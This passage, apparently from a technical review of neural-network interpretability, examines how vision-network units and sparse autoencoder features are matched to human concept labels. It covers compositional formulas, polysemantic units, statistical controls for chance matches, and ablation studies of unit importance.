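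The genetic search meets only the third condition, and only partly, because it has no baseline of randomly chosen filters. Net2Vec's classification test comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but its main results lack an untrained network as a control. It is therefore more certain that combinations outperform the best single filter in this test than by how much.

### Evidence from newer studies

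Combinations can also be chosen without concept labels. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single units with combinations learned this way. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most and decomposed the layer's activations on those images into ten recurring patterns, each a weighted combination of units. They kept the pattern that was most often the strongest.

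A total of 481 people then took part in the two-choice test described earlier. To make it harder to answer by elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the weakly activating examples with images of similar kinds of objects where they could. These are the results with that control:

| Network | Correct for single units | Correct for learned combinations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
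| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People's results improved with layer depth for combinations but showed no clear trend for single units. The two networks looked about equally easy to understand when judged by their single units, but ResNet-50 was clearly ahead when judged by combinations.

The comparison is fair in that it pairs each unit with one combination and uses no labels for either. In a gradient-based check, which estimates how sensitive the output is to a small change, the combinations influenced the network's output at least as much as the units did. But some of the images shown to people had probably also been used to find the combinations, so the test is not fully held out. It also has the usual limits of relying on top images.

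*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) analyses recordings of 159 neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain and reports that directions combining several neurons were easier to interpret than individual neurons. The test used a computer model instead of human participants, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with people.

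Most recent work on vision transformers uses features from sparse autoencoders, and each feature already combines many of the network's units. Researchers still disagree about whether these features are easier to interpret than single units, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes the results so far as inconclusive.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, asked whether even one such feature is enough. They used features from CLIP and DINOv2 and scored them against labels for the attributes of birds and for objects in everyday scenes. The attributes include many that concern parts, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. For each label, they compared the single feature with the highest F1 with a group of up to three features, which fires if any member does. To build the group, they:

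1. chose the feature that best matched the label;
2. set aside the labelled images on which it fired;
3. chose the feature that best matched the remaining ones;
4. stopped when another feature no longer improved F1, or when the group had three members.

Klotz and colleagues found that groups of features scored higher than single features for all four types of autoencoder they tested. When F1 guides every choice, a group can't score lower than the best single feature on the images used for matching, because it starts with that feature and grows only if F1 improves. A more informative comparison is their control, in which they ran the same procedure on an autoencoder with random weights and subtracted its score. They did this because a larger set of features contains more chance matches, even without training. The groups still scored higher after the subtraction.

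Both did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the transformer's full output, so a few features capture only part of the information about these attributes. One reason may be the rule for combining features, which counts a group as firing if any of its features fires. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" that is split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Under this rule, the pair would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies, whereas a weighted sum with a suitable cut-off can require both features at once.

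They also tested the matched features on pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. For example, an image editor might change a bird's breast from plain to spotted while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. A group of features that detects spotted breasts should start firing after the edit. For one type of autoencoder on the bird images, the match with the labels kept improving as the number of features grew, up to 2,048, while the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra features helped the groups predict the labels in ordinary photographs, apparently by relying on things that tend to occur with the attribute instead of the attribute itself.

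## Units that respond to several concepts

A single unit can respond to several concepts that have little in common. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The filter that responded to wheels, legs and paws may be one. A score that allows only one label per unit makes a polysemantic unit look like a poor detector of each of its concepts.

### One label for a unit with two concepts

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a wheel, another 100 show a clock and another 100 show a dinner plate. A unit fires equally strongly on every wheel and clock, and on nothing else.

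| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Clock | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Wheel or clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wheel or clock or plate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With the label "wheel", the 100 firings on clocks count as false alarms, so precision is 0.50. If a unit responded to k equally common concepts, each label would have a precision and an IoU of 1/k. AUC remains high because clocks make up only a ninth of the images without a wheel.

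A precision of 0.50 for "wheel" does not show that the unit is polysemantic. A unit that fires on all the wheels and on 100 images with nothing in common has the same scores for "wheel" as one whose other 100 images share a second concept. Telling them apart requires testing a second label.

The result also depends on the mix of images. If only 10 images showed a clock, "wheel" would have a precision of 100/110, or 0.91, and the unit would look like a good wheel detector. The choice of labels also affects the result. If there were a label for "round things with lines from the centre", the unit might turn out to detect a single concept.

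### Building labels with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by replacing each unit's single label with a logical formula. "Wheel OR clock" marks pixels that belong to either concept, "wheel AND black" marks pixels that belong to both, and "water AND NOT blue" marks water pixels that are not blue.

Their vocabulary had 1,105 concepts, which gives about 12 billion formulas of three concepts if each order counts separately. They therefore used a beam search, which follows only the most promising formulas:

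1. Compute the IoU of every single concept with the unit's active region and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each of the operators.
3. Compute the IoU of the new formulas and keep the ten best overall.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the one with the highest IoU.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested formulas that combine several concepts on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per formula to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little.

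For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula combining three concepts reached 0.12, and one combining ten reached 0.17. The longest formula included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excluded football fields. "Bullring" was therefore a misleading name for a unit that responds to sports fields in general.

A unit can need a long formula but arguably have only one meaning, so formula length does not measure how polysemantic a unit is. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 40 of them (31%) fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Among the other 88, they found 50 whose concepts had related names, 10 that responded to a narrower version of a concept, and 28 whose concepts looked alike but had unrelated names. They interpret one of these 28, with the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape",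 as a detector of vertical rails, which the dataset does not label. Someone who missed the rails would have called this unit polysemantic, so the 31% depends heavily on who reads the formulas.

Mu and Andreas also found that 42% of the single-concept labels were assigned to just one unit, compared with 97% of the formulas with up to three concepts. They take this as evidence that the units are specialised, but the evidence is weak because, with billions of formulas available, even two very similar units would rarely receive the same one.

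### Why longer formulas score higher

The search for formulas of up to ten concepts also considers shorter ones, so raising the limit only adds options. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, compared single labels with three-concept formulas in four networks. In each network, the formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of the units.

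An added concept does not have to fit well to raise the score. Let I be the number of pixels that the formula shares with the active region, and U the number in their union. Adding "OR c" brings in i more active pixels and e inactive ones:

new IoU = (I + i) / (U + e)

Adding a concept raises the IoU if the ratio of active to inactive pixels it adds is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, a concept therefore helps if more than about 5.6% of the pixels it adds are active.

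A concept placed at random would usually fail even this test, since the unit is active on only 0.5% of all pixels. But a rare concept can pass by luck, and the search has hundreds to choose from. The dataset has about 22,000 images, so a unit's active pixels add up to the area of about 111 whole images. Suppose the best single label covers the same area and has an IoU of 0.059, which means an overlap of 12.4 images' worth of pixels. Now add nine rare scenes with five images each, and suppose the unit happens to be active on a fifth of their area:

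(12.4 + 9) / (209.6 + 36) = 0.087

These 45 images would produce about 70% of the average gain that Mu and Andreas report. The example is invented, but it shows that a gain of this size could come from a few unusual images.

The most direct way to check whether a formula fits a unit only by chance is to search for the formula on one half of the images and score it on the other half. "Wheel OR clock" would keep its perfect score, but the nine rare scenes would probably lose most of their contribution. Mu and Andreas chose and scored their formulas on the same images.

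Held-out images alone are not enough, for the same reason as with combinations of filters. Running the search on an untrained copy of the network shows what IoU the search can reach when the units have learned nothing.

A length penalty requires each added concept to raise IoU by a minimum amount. With a minimum of 0.01, the sports-field unit would keep its first two additions, which raise IoU by about 0.035 each on average, but not the next seven, which add about 0.007 each. The penalty keeps formulas readable, but the minimum is arbitrary, and a short formula can still match the unit by chance.

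The pixel scores are a further reason to doubt that missing concepts explain most of the low scores. In La Rosa and colleagues' ResNet-18 results, three-concept formulas raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of active pixels that fell on the label rose only from 14% to 15%. Some units may well behave like the wheel-and-clock unit, where the right formula doubles this share. But on average, 85% of the active pixels fell outside the label even with the best formula the search found.

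### A score that does not reward length

Makinwa and colleagues proposed a different score, detection accuracy. It is the share of label-containing images where the unit's active region overlaps the label at all, so it is a form of recall. (La Rosa and colleagues use the same name for recall counted in pixels.) By this score, the single label scored higher than the three-concept formula for 38% to 56% of units, depending on the network.

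Detection accuracy falls when a label includes extra concepts that the unit rarely detects. But it cannot identify the wheel-and-clock unit as responding to both concepts, because "wheel", "clock" and "wheel OR clock" all score 1.00 when the unit never misses any of them. If two concepts never share an image, the score for "A OR B" is a weighted average of the scores for A and B, so it cannot be higher than both. This is the same weakness that recall has in the altered-label tests, where it does not fall when a label is too narrow.

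When Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose among the formulas in the beam, about 86% of the ResNet-18 units received a single concept. They then used accuracy only to decide when to stop the search, and still chose the formulas by IoU. Formula lengths varied more, but 245 of the 512 units still received one concept. Even this rule would stop the search too early for a unit with two equally reliable concepts.

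### Different concepts at different strengths

All of these formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations, so they can miss a second concept that activates the unit moderately.

La Rosa and colleagues found a formula for each of five activation ranges and reported one unit whose labels included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. They inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the highest activations.

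Much of that increase could come from having more labels to compare. If each of the five ranges had an independent 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, 84% of units (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one such range. The "default labels" described earlier are also a concern, because they appeared in most of the lowest ranges and 37% of the second-lowest, but in almost none of the upper three. A count restricted to the upper three would be more convincing. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgements subjective and the numbers only an indication.

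There is better evidence that the weaker activations matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most accounted for 1.5% of the total change, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

### Weighted sums of concepts

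Oikarinen and Weng replaced the formula with a weighted sum that predicts the unit's activation on an image x:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present. It comes from either human labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image. If clocks activate the unit half as strongly as wheels, the prediction is "1 × wheel + 0.5 × clock". A logical formula cannot express this difference because it treats the unit as either on or off.

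To find the weights, they used 70% of the images to predict the activations, then added concepts one at a time until another no longer helped enough or there were ten. They scored the result on a separate 20% of the images by the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
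| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The test images are new, so the weighted sums cannot score higher just by fitting the images used to choose them. This makes the improvement more convincing than a rise in IoU on the search images. Only part of it comes from allowing several concepts, because the weighted sums also cover the full range of activations, while the two older methods choose their labels from the strongest ones. SigLIP has a further advantage because another version of SigLIP makes the test predictions, although it kept its lead when Oikarinen and Weng used a different kind of model to make them.

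One ResNet-50 unit had "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled" among its most heavily weighted concepts. It also responded to dogs and similar animals at lower activations, but the older methods missed this response.

Even the better sums leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. The SigLIP sums averaged only 0.07 on a scale where always using the unit's average activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

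The method also does not account for where in the image a unit is active. It can show that a unit responds to pictures of both cars and clocks, but it cannot reliably show whether the unit responds to a car's wheel or to the rest of the car.

### Searching for the best possible formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it keeps only the few highest-scoring partial formulas at each step, and one it drops might have scored highest once extended. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

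The method calculates an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that any extension of each unfinished formula could reach. If the upper limit for formulas starting with "wheel" is 0.08 and another formula is certain to reach 0.09, the search can discard the "wheel" formulas without scoring them. It keeps exploring the candidates with the highest upper limits until none can beat the best formula found.

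The results for formulas of up to three concepts show that beam search was often wrong but rarely by much. The two IoU columns average over the units for which the methods gave different formulas:

| Network | Units with a non-optimal formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

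Poor searching is therefore not the reason these scores are low. On the most complex labels, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit and an improved beam search took about two, so the gain in IoU alone hardly justifies the extra time.

Some of the changes affect a formula's meaning more than its score. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't support that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and doesn't suggest that the unit ignores them.

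"Optimal" means only the highest IoU on the images used, among formulas built by adding one new concept at a time. A search that fits those images better can also fit their chance patterns better, so the formula it finds still needs to be tested on held-out images.

### Splitting the unit instead of lengthening the label

Another approach keeps the single label and changes the unit. The sparse autoencoders described earlier rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In its simplest form, an autoencoder computes

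z = max(0, W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

where x holds the layer's activations, z holds the features, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. W, V and b are learned. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping most of z at zero, and uses no concept labels.

An autoencoder trained on a layer's activations can separate wheels from clocks, even when one unit responds to both, if other units respond to them differently. Suppose wheels activate units A and B, while clocks activate A and C. Unit A is polysemantic, but each pair of units corresponds to one object, so the autoencoder can learn a feature for each. If wheels and clocks produced identical activations throughout the layer, no autoencoder could tell them apart, because those activations are its only input.

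Autoencoders can also split a concept too finely. One feature might fire only on bicycle wheels and another only on car wheels. If the two kinds are equally common, each feature has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.50 for "wheel". The wheel-and-clock unit has the reverse, a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00. The IoU is 0.50 in both cases, so precision and recall are needed to tell the two problems apart.

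Klotz and colleagues scored features against labels for 312 bird attributes and 80 kinds of object, using autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features. They counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero. The labels applied to whole images, and the autoencoders received a single summary of each image, so they could not test whether a feature was active on the right part.

In one example from the study, three of the four images that most activated the features matched to the label "orange upperparts" lacked that label. The birds in those three images were orange underneath, so the features had apparently captured the colour but not the body part.

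### Do more features raise the best match?

More features raise the best match, even without training. Klotz and colleagues scored untrained autoencoders of increasing size on both datasets, using activations from CLIP and DINOv2. The average best match rose steadily with the number of features in all four combinations of dataset and model.

A larger set of features can have a higher best score by chance, so it should not get credit for that score alone. Suppose 5 of 100 images show a wheel, and each feature fires on 5 images at random. A feature that fires on three of the wheel images has an F1 of 0.60, and the chance of firing on at least three is about 0.0006. The chance that at least one feature does this well is 7% with 128 features and 91% with 4,096. The effect is weaker with more images.

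Klotz and colleagues subtracted the untrained score, which makes the comparison fairer. On the bird attributes with CLIP, the corrected score peaked at 256 or 512 features for two types of autoencoder and at 2,048 for a third, while groups of features in the fourth type kept improving up to 4,096. On the objects, larger autoencoders generally did better or about the same. Increasing the size can therefore bring real improvements, depending on the data and the type of autoencoder.

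Some other measures of interpretability cannot make this correction because they are barely affected by training. One score, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another, changed little when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations.

Klotz and colleagues did not score the transformers' original units in the same way, so their results do not show that the features match human labels better than the units. A fair comparison would sample equal numbers of units and features and meet the other conditions given earlier for combinations of filters, including held-out images and an untrained control. For object parts, it would also need labels for regions as well as whole images. Researchers could then compare where a feature activates with the outline of a wheel, provided the autoencoder was trained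 on the activations of individual image patches, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

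## What a high score does not show

The imaginary wheel filter could score well on every measure so far and still not be a wheel detector. The match could be luck, because the procedure tried more than a thousand labels. The filter could be responding to something that usually appears with wheels, such as cars or roads. Even if it does respond to wheels, the rest of the network might hardly use its output. Each possibility needs its own test, because ruling out one does not rule out the others.

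### The best of 306,000 scores

A layer of 256 filters and Broden's 1,197 concepts make 306,432 pairs. Network Dissection scores them all and keeps the best concept for each filter. Suppose a filter that has nothing to do with any concept has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the cut-off for each one. If the concepts were independent, the chance that it passes for at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹¹⁹⁷ ≈ 0.70

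About 179 of the 256 filters would then receive a meaningless label. Real concepts overlap, since images with roads often have cars too, so there are fewer than 1,197 separate chances.

Choosing the best label also inflates the scores of filters that are somewhat related to a concept. Suppose a filter has a true IoU of 0.03 with each of 20 vehicle-related concepts, and sampling error shifts each measured score by about 0.01 up or down. The highest of the 20 measured scores will be about 0.049 on average. The filter passes the 0.04 cut-off even though all its true scores are below it, and chance determines which of the 20 labels it gets.

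### Controls for chance

Shuffling the labels shows how high the best score can get by luck:

1. Leave the activations alone, but give each image the complete set of labels from another image, chosen at random.
2. Score the filter against all the concepts and write down only the highest score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count how many of the 1,000 scores are at least as high as the filter's real one.

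If fewer than about 50 are, that filter's score is unlikely to be due to luck. Recording the highest score in the whole layer at step 2 would also account for the search over all 256 filters.

The labels have to be swapped between images as whole maps. Shuffling individual pixels would break wheels into scattered dots, and high scores would then occur by chance much less often than they do with real shapes. Moving whole maps also keeps wheels near the bottom of the picture, so a filter that fires near the bottom of every image won't beat chance for that reason alone. In Broden, maps should be swapped only between images with the same types of label.

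The wheel filter easily passes a version of this test that uses whole images. It fires on 80 of 1,000 images, 100 of the 1,000 show a wheel, and the IoU is 0.50. With shuffled labels, about 8 of the 80 images would be labeled as showing a wheel, which gives an IoU of 0.05. If the filter were compared with 1,197 shuffled concepts, each as common as wheels, the best match would overlap on about 17 images, an IoU of 0.10.

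Shuffling is a weak test because it only rules out that the filter and the label are unrelated. A filter that responds to anything bright would pass it for the label "sky". Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, as suggested earlier for combinations and formulas, is a stricter control because random filters respond to brightness too.

Choosing the label on one half of the images and scoring it on the other, as suggested earlier for formulas, removes the inflation. In the example with 20 vehicle concepts, the winner would score about 0.049 on the first half and about 0.03 on the second. Swapping the halves shows whether the same label wins again. Near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, should stay in the same half. Splitting works poorly for rare concepts. Some Broden labels have as few as ten images, which leaves five in each half.

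The score on the second half should also have a confidence interval. For the wheel filter, 60 of 80 firings are on wheels, which gives a precision of 0.75 with a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.83. With 6 correct firings out of 8, the precision would be the same, but the interval would run from 0.41 to 0.93. For IoU, a researcher can redraw the set of images at random many times, allowing repeats, calculate the IoU each time, and take the range of the middle 95% of the scores. An interval calculated on the images used to choose the label is too optimistic, because it doesn't account for the label having been chosen to fit those images.

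### Wheel, car, road or circle

A filter can pass all of these controls without responding to wheels. Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 images, 95 show cars with visible wheels, 5 show bicycles and 5 show cars with hidden wheels. A car detector that fires on all 100 cars but does not respond to wheels would have a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.95 for "wheel", because its output would be wrong only on the five bicycles and the five cars with hidden wheels.

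Real units show signs of this. In their longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues followed individual units while a network learned to recognise scenes. Two units first matched "road", but one ended up as a car detector and the other as an airplane detector. A unit in another network responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

In one experiment, a network that recognised objects was retrained to recognise scenes, and the labels of 117 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer changed. For 96 of these units, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Retraining changes the weights, so what these units respond to also changed to some extent, but the results suggest that many labels name one example of a more general visual pattern.

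To find out what the wheel filter responds to, a researcher needs images without the things that usually appear with wheels. The table shows how each kind of detector should respond.

| Image | Wheel detector | Car detector | Road detector | Round-shape detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road, wheels visible | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Wheel leaning against a wall | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |
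| Car on grass, wheels out of sight | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Clock or dinner plate | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Empty road | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |

Most photographs of wheels resemble the first row, which cannot distinguish between the four. A single average of the filter's firing rate would mostly reflect that row, so the rate should be reported for each row separately. The other rows do not need many images. For example, if the filter fires on none of 30 images of cars without wheels, its true firing rate on such images is probably below 10%.

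Cars with hidden wheels are the hardest images to make, because a car behind a hedge differs from other cars in more than its wheels. Editing the photograph avoids this but can leave traces. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out parts to see how much the network relied on them, and noted that the outline of the part remained visible. A blacked-out wheel is still a dark disc, so a filter for round shapes, or even for wheels, might keep firing. Filling the area with a plausible background would be better. Covering a patch of the door of the same size is a useful comparison, because any edit may reduce the activation a little.

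Their experiment is the closest to a hidden-wheel test on this network, but it recorded the network's score for the object class, while a hidden-wheel test would need the filter's activation. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses. They suggest that this is because the wheels of buses are often out of view in the dataset.

The filter that responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats may likewise be responding to their position, since all three are usually at the bottom of the object and touch the ground. Nobody has tested this, but running the filter on a photograph of a wheel hanging on a wall would be a first step.

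### When labels are missing

Incomplete annotations cause the opposite error, making a good filter look worse than it is. As in the missing-labels test, correct detections of unlabeled parts count as false alarms and lower the filter's precision. Checking a few dozen false alarms by hand is usually enough to find the problem.

A filter can also get the wrong name if the part it detects has no label. Bicycle wheel hubs, for example, are one of the 29 unannotated parts that the human judges found. A filter that detects hubs would probably match "wheel" best, and it could even score fairly well for "wheel" if the regressor learned to draw a wheel-sized box around each hub.

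### One unit, two probe datasets

Someone who scores the same unit on different images may end up with a different label. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They used two of the collections in Broden: ADE20K, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Of the 123 units they labelled, 60 received very different labels from the two. Here are five of their examples:

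| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two rows as the same or similar concepts and the other three as wildly different. That is generous to unit 435, because a runway is the typical background of an airplane, and calling the unit a runway detector is a different claim from calling it an airplane detector. Washers and bicycles may also be more alike than they first seem, since both have a large circle.

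Many of the changes are probably due to how often each concept appears. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20K images. Network Dissection makes every unit fire on 0.5% of positions, so a perfect bus filter could have an IoU of 1.00 where buses cover 0.5% of the pixels, but at most 0.04 where they cover 0.02%. In the second case, another label can have a higher IoU and be assigned to the filter instead.

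Ramaswamy and colleagues think it unlikely that the relabelled units are polysemantic, with each dataset revealing one of their concepts, because the concept from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. But a rare concept would score that low even if the unit detected it perfectly. Measuring pixel precision and recall at a threshold carried over from the first dataset would help show whether the units are polysemantic.

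Directions that combine many units can also depend on the dataset used to learn them. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it, once on each of two datasets. The directions separated images from their own dataset reasonably well, with average AUCs above 85%, but the two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Some of this difference may be harmless, because a layer with hundreds of units has many directions that separate a small set of images about equally well.

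One recommendation is to choose a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, which is sensible for describing what a unit does in normal use. However, such a dataset will also have wheels mostly on cars, so it can't replace images with unusual combinations of parts and objects.

### Removing filters from AlexNet

According to Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it activates together with the concept and if removing or changing that part affects the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. Scores against labels test only the first condition, while ablation tests the second.

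Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set the activation map of each layer-5 filter in AlexNet to zero and recorded how far the network's score for the correct object class fell, averaged over all images of the class. They called a filter discriminative for a class if the fall was more than twice the standard deviation across the 256 filters. On average, 9 filters met this standard for a given class. They then looked up how the human judges had described those filters:

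| Judges' description | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Other concept | 10% | 30% |
| No concept | 78% | 18% |

A filter that people recognise as a part detector is much more likely than other filters to matter for the class. But for a typical class, 18 filters match a semantic part, and only about 4 of them are among the 9 discriminative filters. Removing any of the other 14 or so makes little difference. This is the study's strongest evidence that a recognisable filter need not be important.

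They also removed filters in groups. The full network's average class score was 69.2. Removing the roughly 9 discriminative filters lowered it by 48.6 points, or about 5.4 per filter, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8, or about 0.12 per filter.

The count of 9 filters is less informative than it seems, because the threshold is relative. If the effects of the 256 filters followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 6 would exceed two standard deviations however small the effects were. The group result is more informative, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose the filters for their large effects and apparently measured the group on the same images. Choosing the filters on one half of the images and measuring the effect of removing them on the other would give a less biased estimate, though the gap is so large that it would probably remain.

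### Are selective units important?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked at one class at a time, while Morcos and colleagues measured how removing each unit changed the network's total test loss. They then compared this change with the unit's class selectivity, using the index based on average activations. If the network relies mainly on selective units, removing them should increase the loss the most.

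Morcos and colleagues found that units more selective for a class were not more important to the network. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective filters tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the researchers found no sign that selective filters mattered more. They concluded that methods that study highly selective units may be misleading, but warned that the result might not apply to units selective for features, which would include object parts.

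Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50%. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the three classes whose accuracy fell most when a wheel unit was removed were all classes in which wheels are an important part.

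#### Why the averages disagree

With equal numbers of test images per class, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. If the drops for the bed unit are in percentage points, youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.10 points, half of the overall drop. Other classes may improve, because the network no longer mistakes them for bedrooms.

These two invented units show how the choice of average can reverse a ranking:

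| | Effect of removal | Overall drop | Largest class drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | One class loses 50 points | 0.14 points | 50 points |
| General unit | All 365 classes lose 0.5 points | 0.50 points | 0.5 points |

Removing the general unit lowers overall accuracy more than three times as much as removing the selective unit, but removing the selective unit lowers accuracy on the worst-affected class a hundred times as much. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real units, where removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but did more damage to the worst-affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise describes some units as important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

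Averaging explains the ImageNet result better than the CIFAR-10 result. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, which is hard to overlook. The lack of any relationship in the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network suggests that many selective filters there really had little individual effect.

#### How strong is the class-by-class evidence?

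A unit's largest accuracy drop across the 365 classes is another score chosen from many, so part of it is luck. The test set had 200 images per scene class. If removing a unit changed the result for 10% of images, at random and equally in both directions, the accuracy of a class would vary by about 2 points, and the worst of the 365 classes would lose 6 or 7 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop above 10%. Drops just above that level could be partly noise, but drops of 23% or 50% could not. The ImageNet test set had only 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, so under the same assumption, chance alone could produce a drop of about 14 points.

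Zhou and colleagues controlled for the effect of picking the class that an ablation hurts most. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new directions to zero and reversed the rotation. They picked the worst class for these ablations too, but the largest drops in class accuracy were smaller than those from ablating the original units. The units therefore carry more class-specific information than random directions do.

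However, some concentration of the damage is unavoidable. If a unit is active only on bedrooms, setting it to zero cannot change the result for any other image, so it is as expected that selective units affect few classes. The size of the effect is more informative, because the network could have made little use of the unit or had several others like it.

One test checked whether a unit's IoU scores predict what the network uses it for. A simple classifier took a unit's scores for all the concepts and predicted which of the 365 classes removing the unit would damage most. On units from networks not used in its training, it was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess. The scores therefore contain information about what a unit is for, but the classifier chose the wrong class for about six units in ten.

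Removing several units did more damage. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy for a class, that accuracy fell by about 28% after five units and more than 40% after ten. Removing random units had a negligible effect. As in the AlexNet part study, the comparison favours the chosen units, because a search selected them for their effect on accuracy and the random units were not selected this way.

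Ablation results also depend on the value that replaces a filter's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a filter to its average activation harmed the network more than setting it to zero, and they used zero. Neither value is clearly the right way to represent a missing unit, so a careful study would report results with both.

### Training against selectivity

Removing one unit at a time can miss an important function if other units duplicate it. If a network has two identical wheel filters, removing either may have little effect even though the network depends on wheels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how much selectivity a network learns in the first place. They trained networks to minimise

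loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

where the average covers all the convolutional layers. A negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them.

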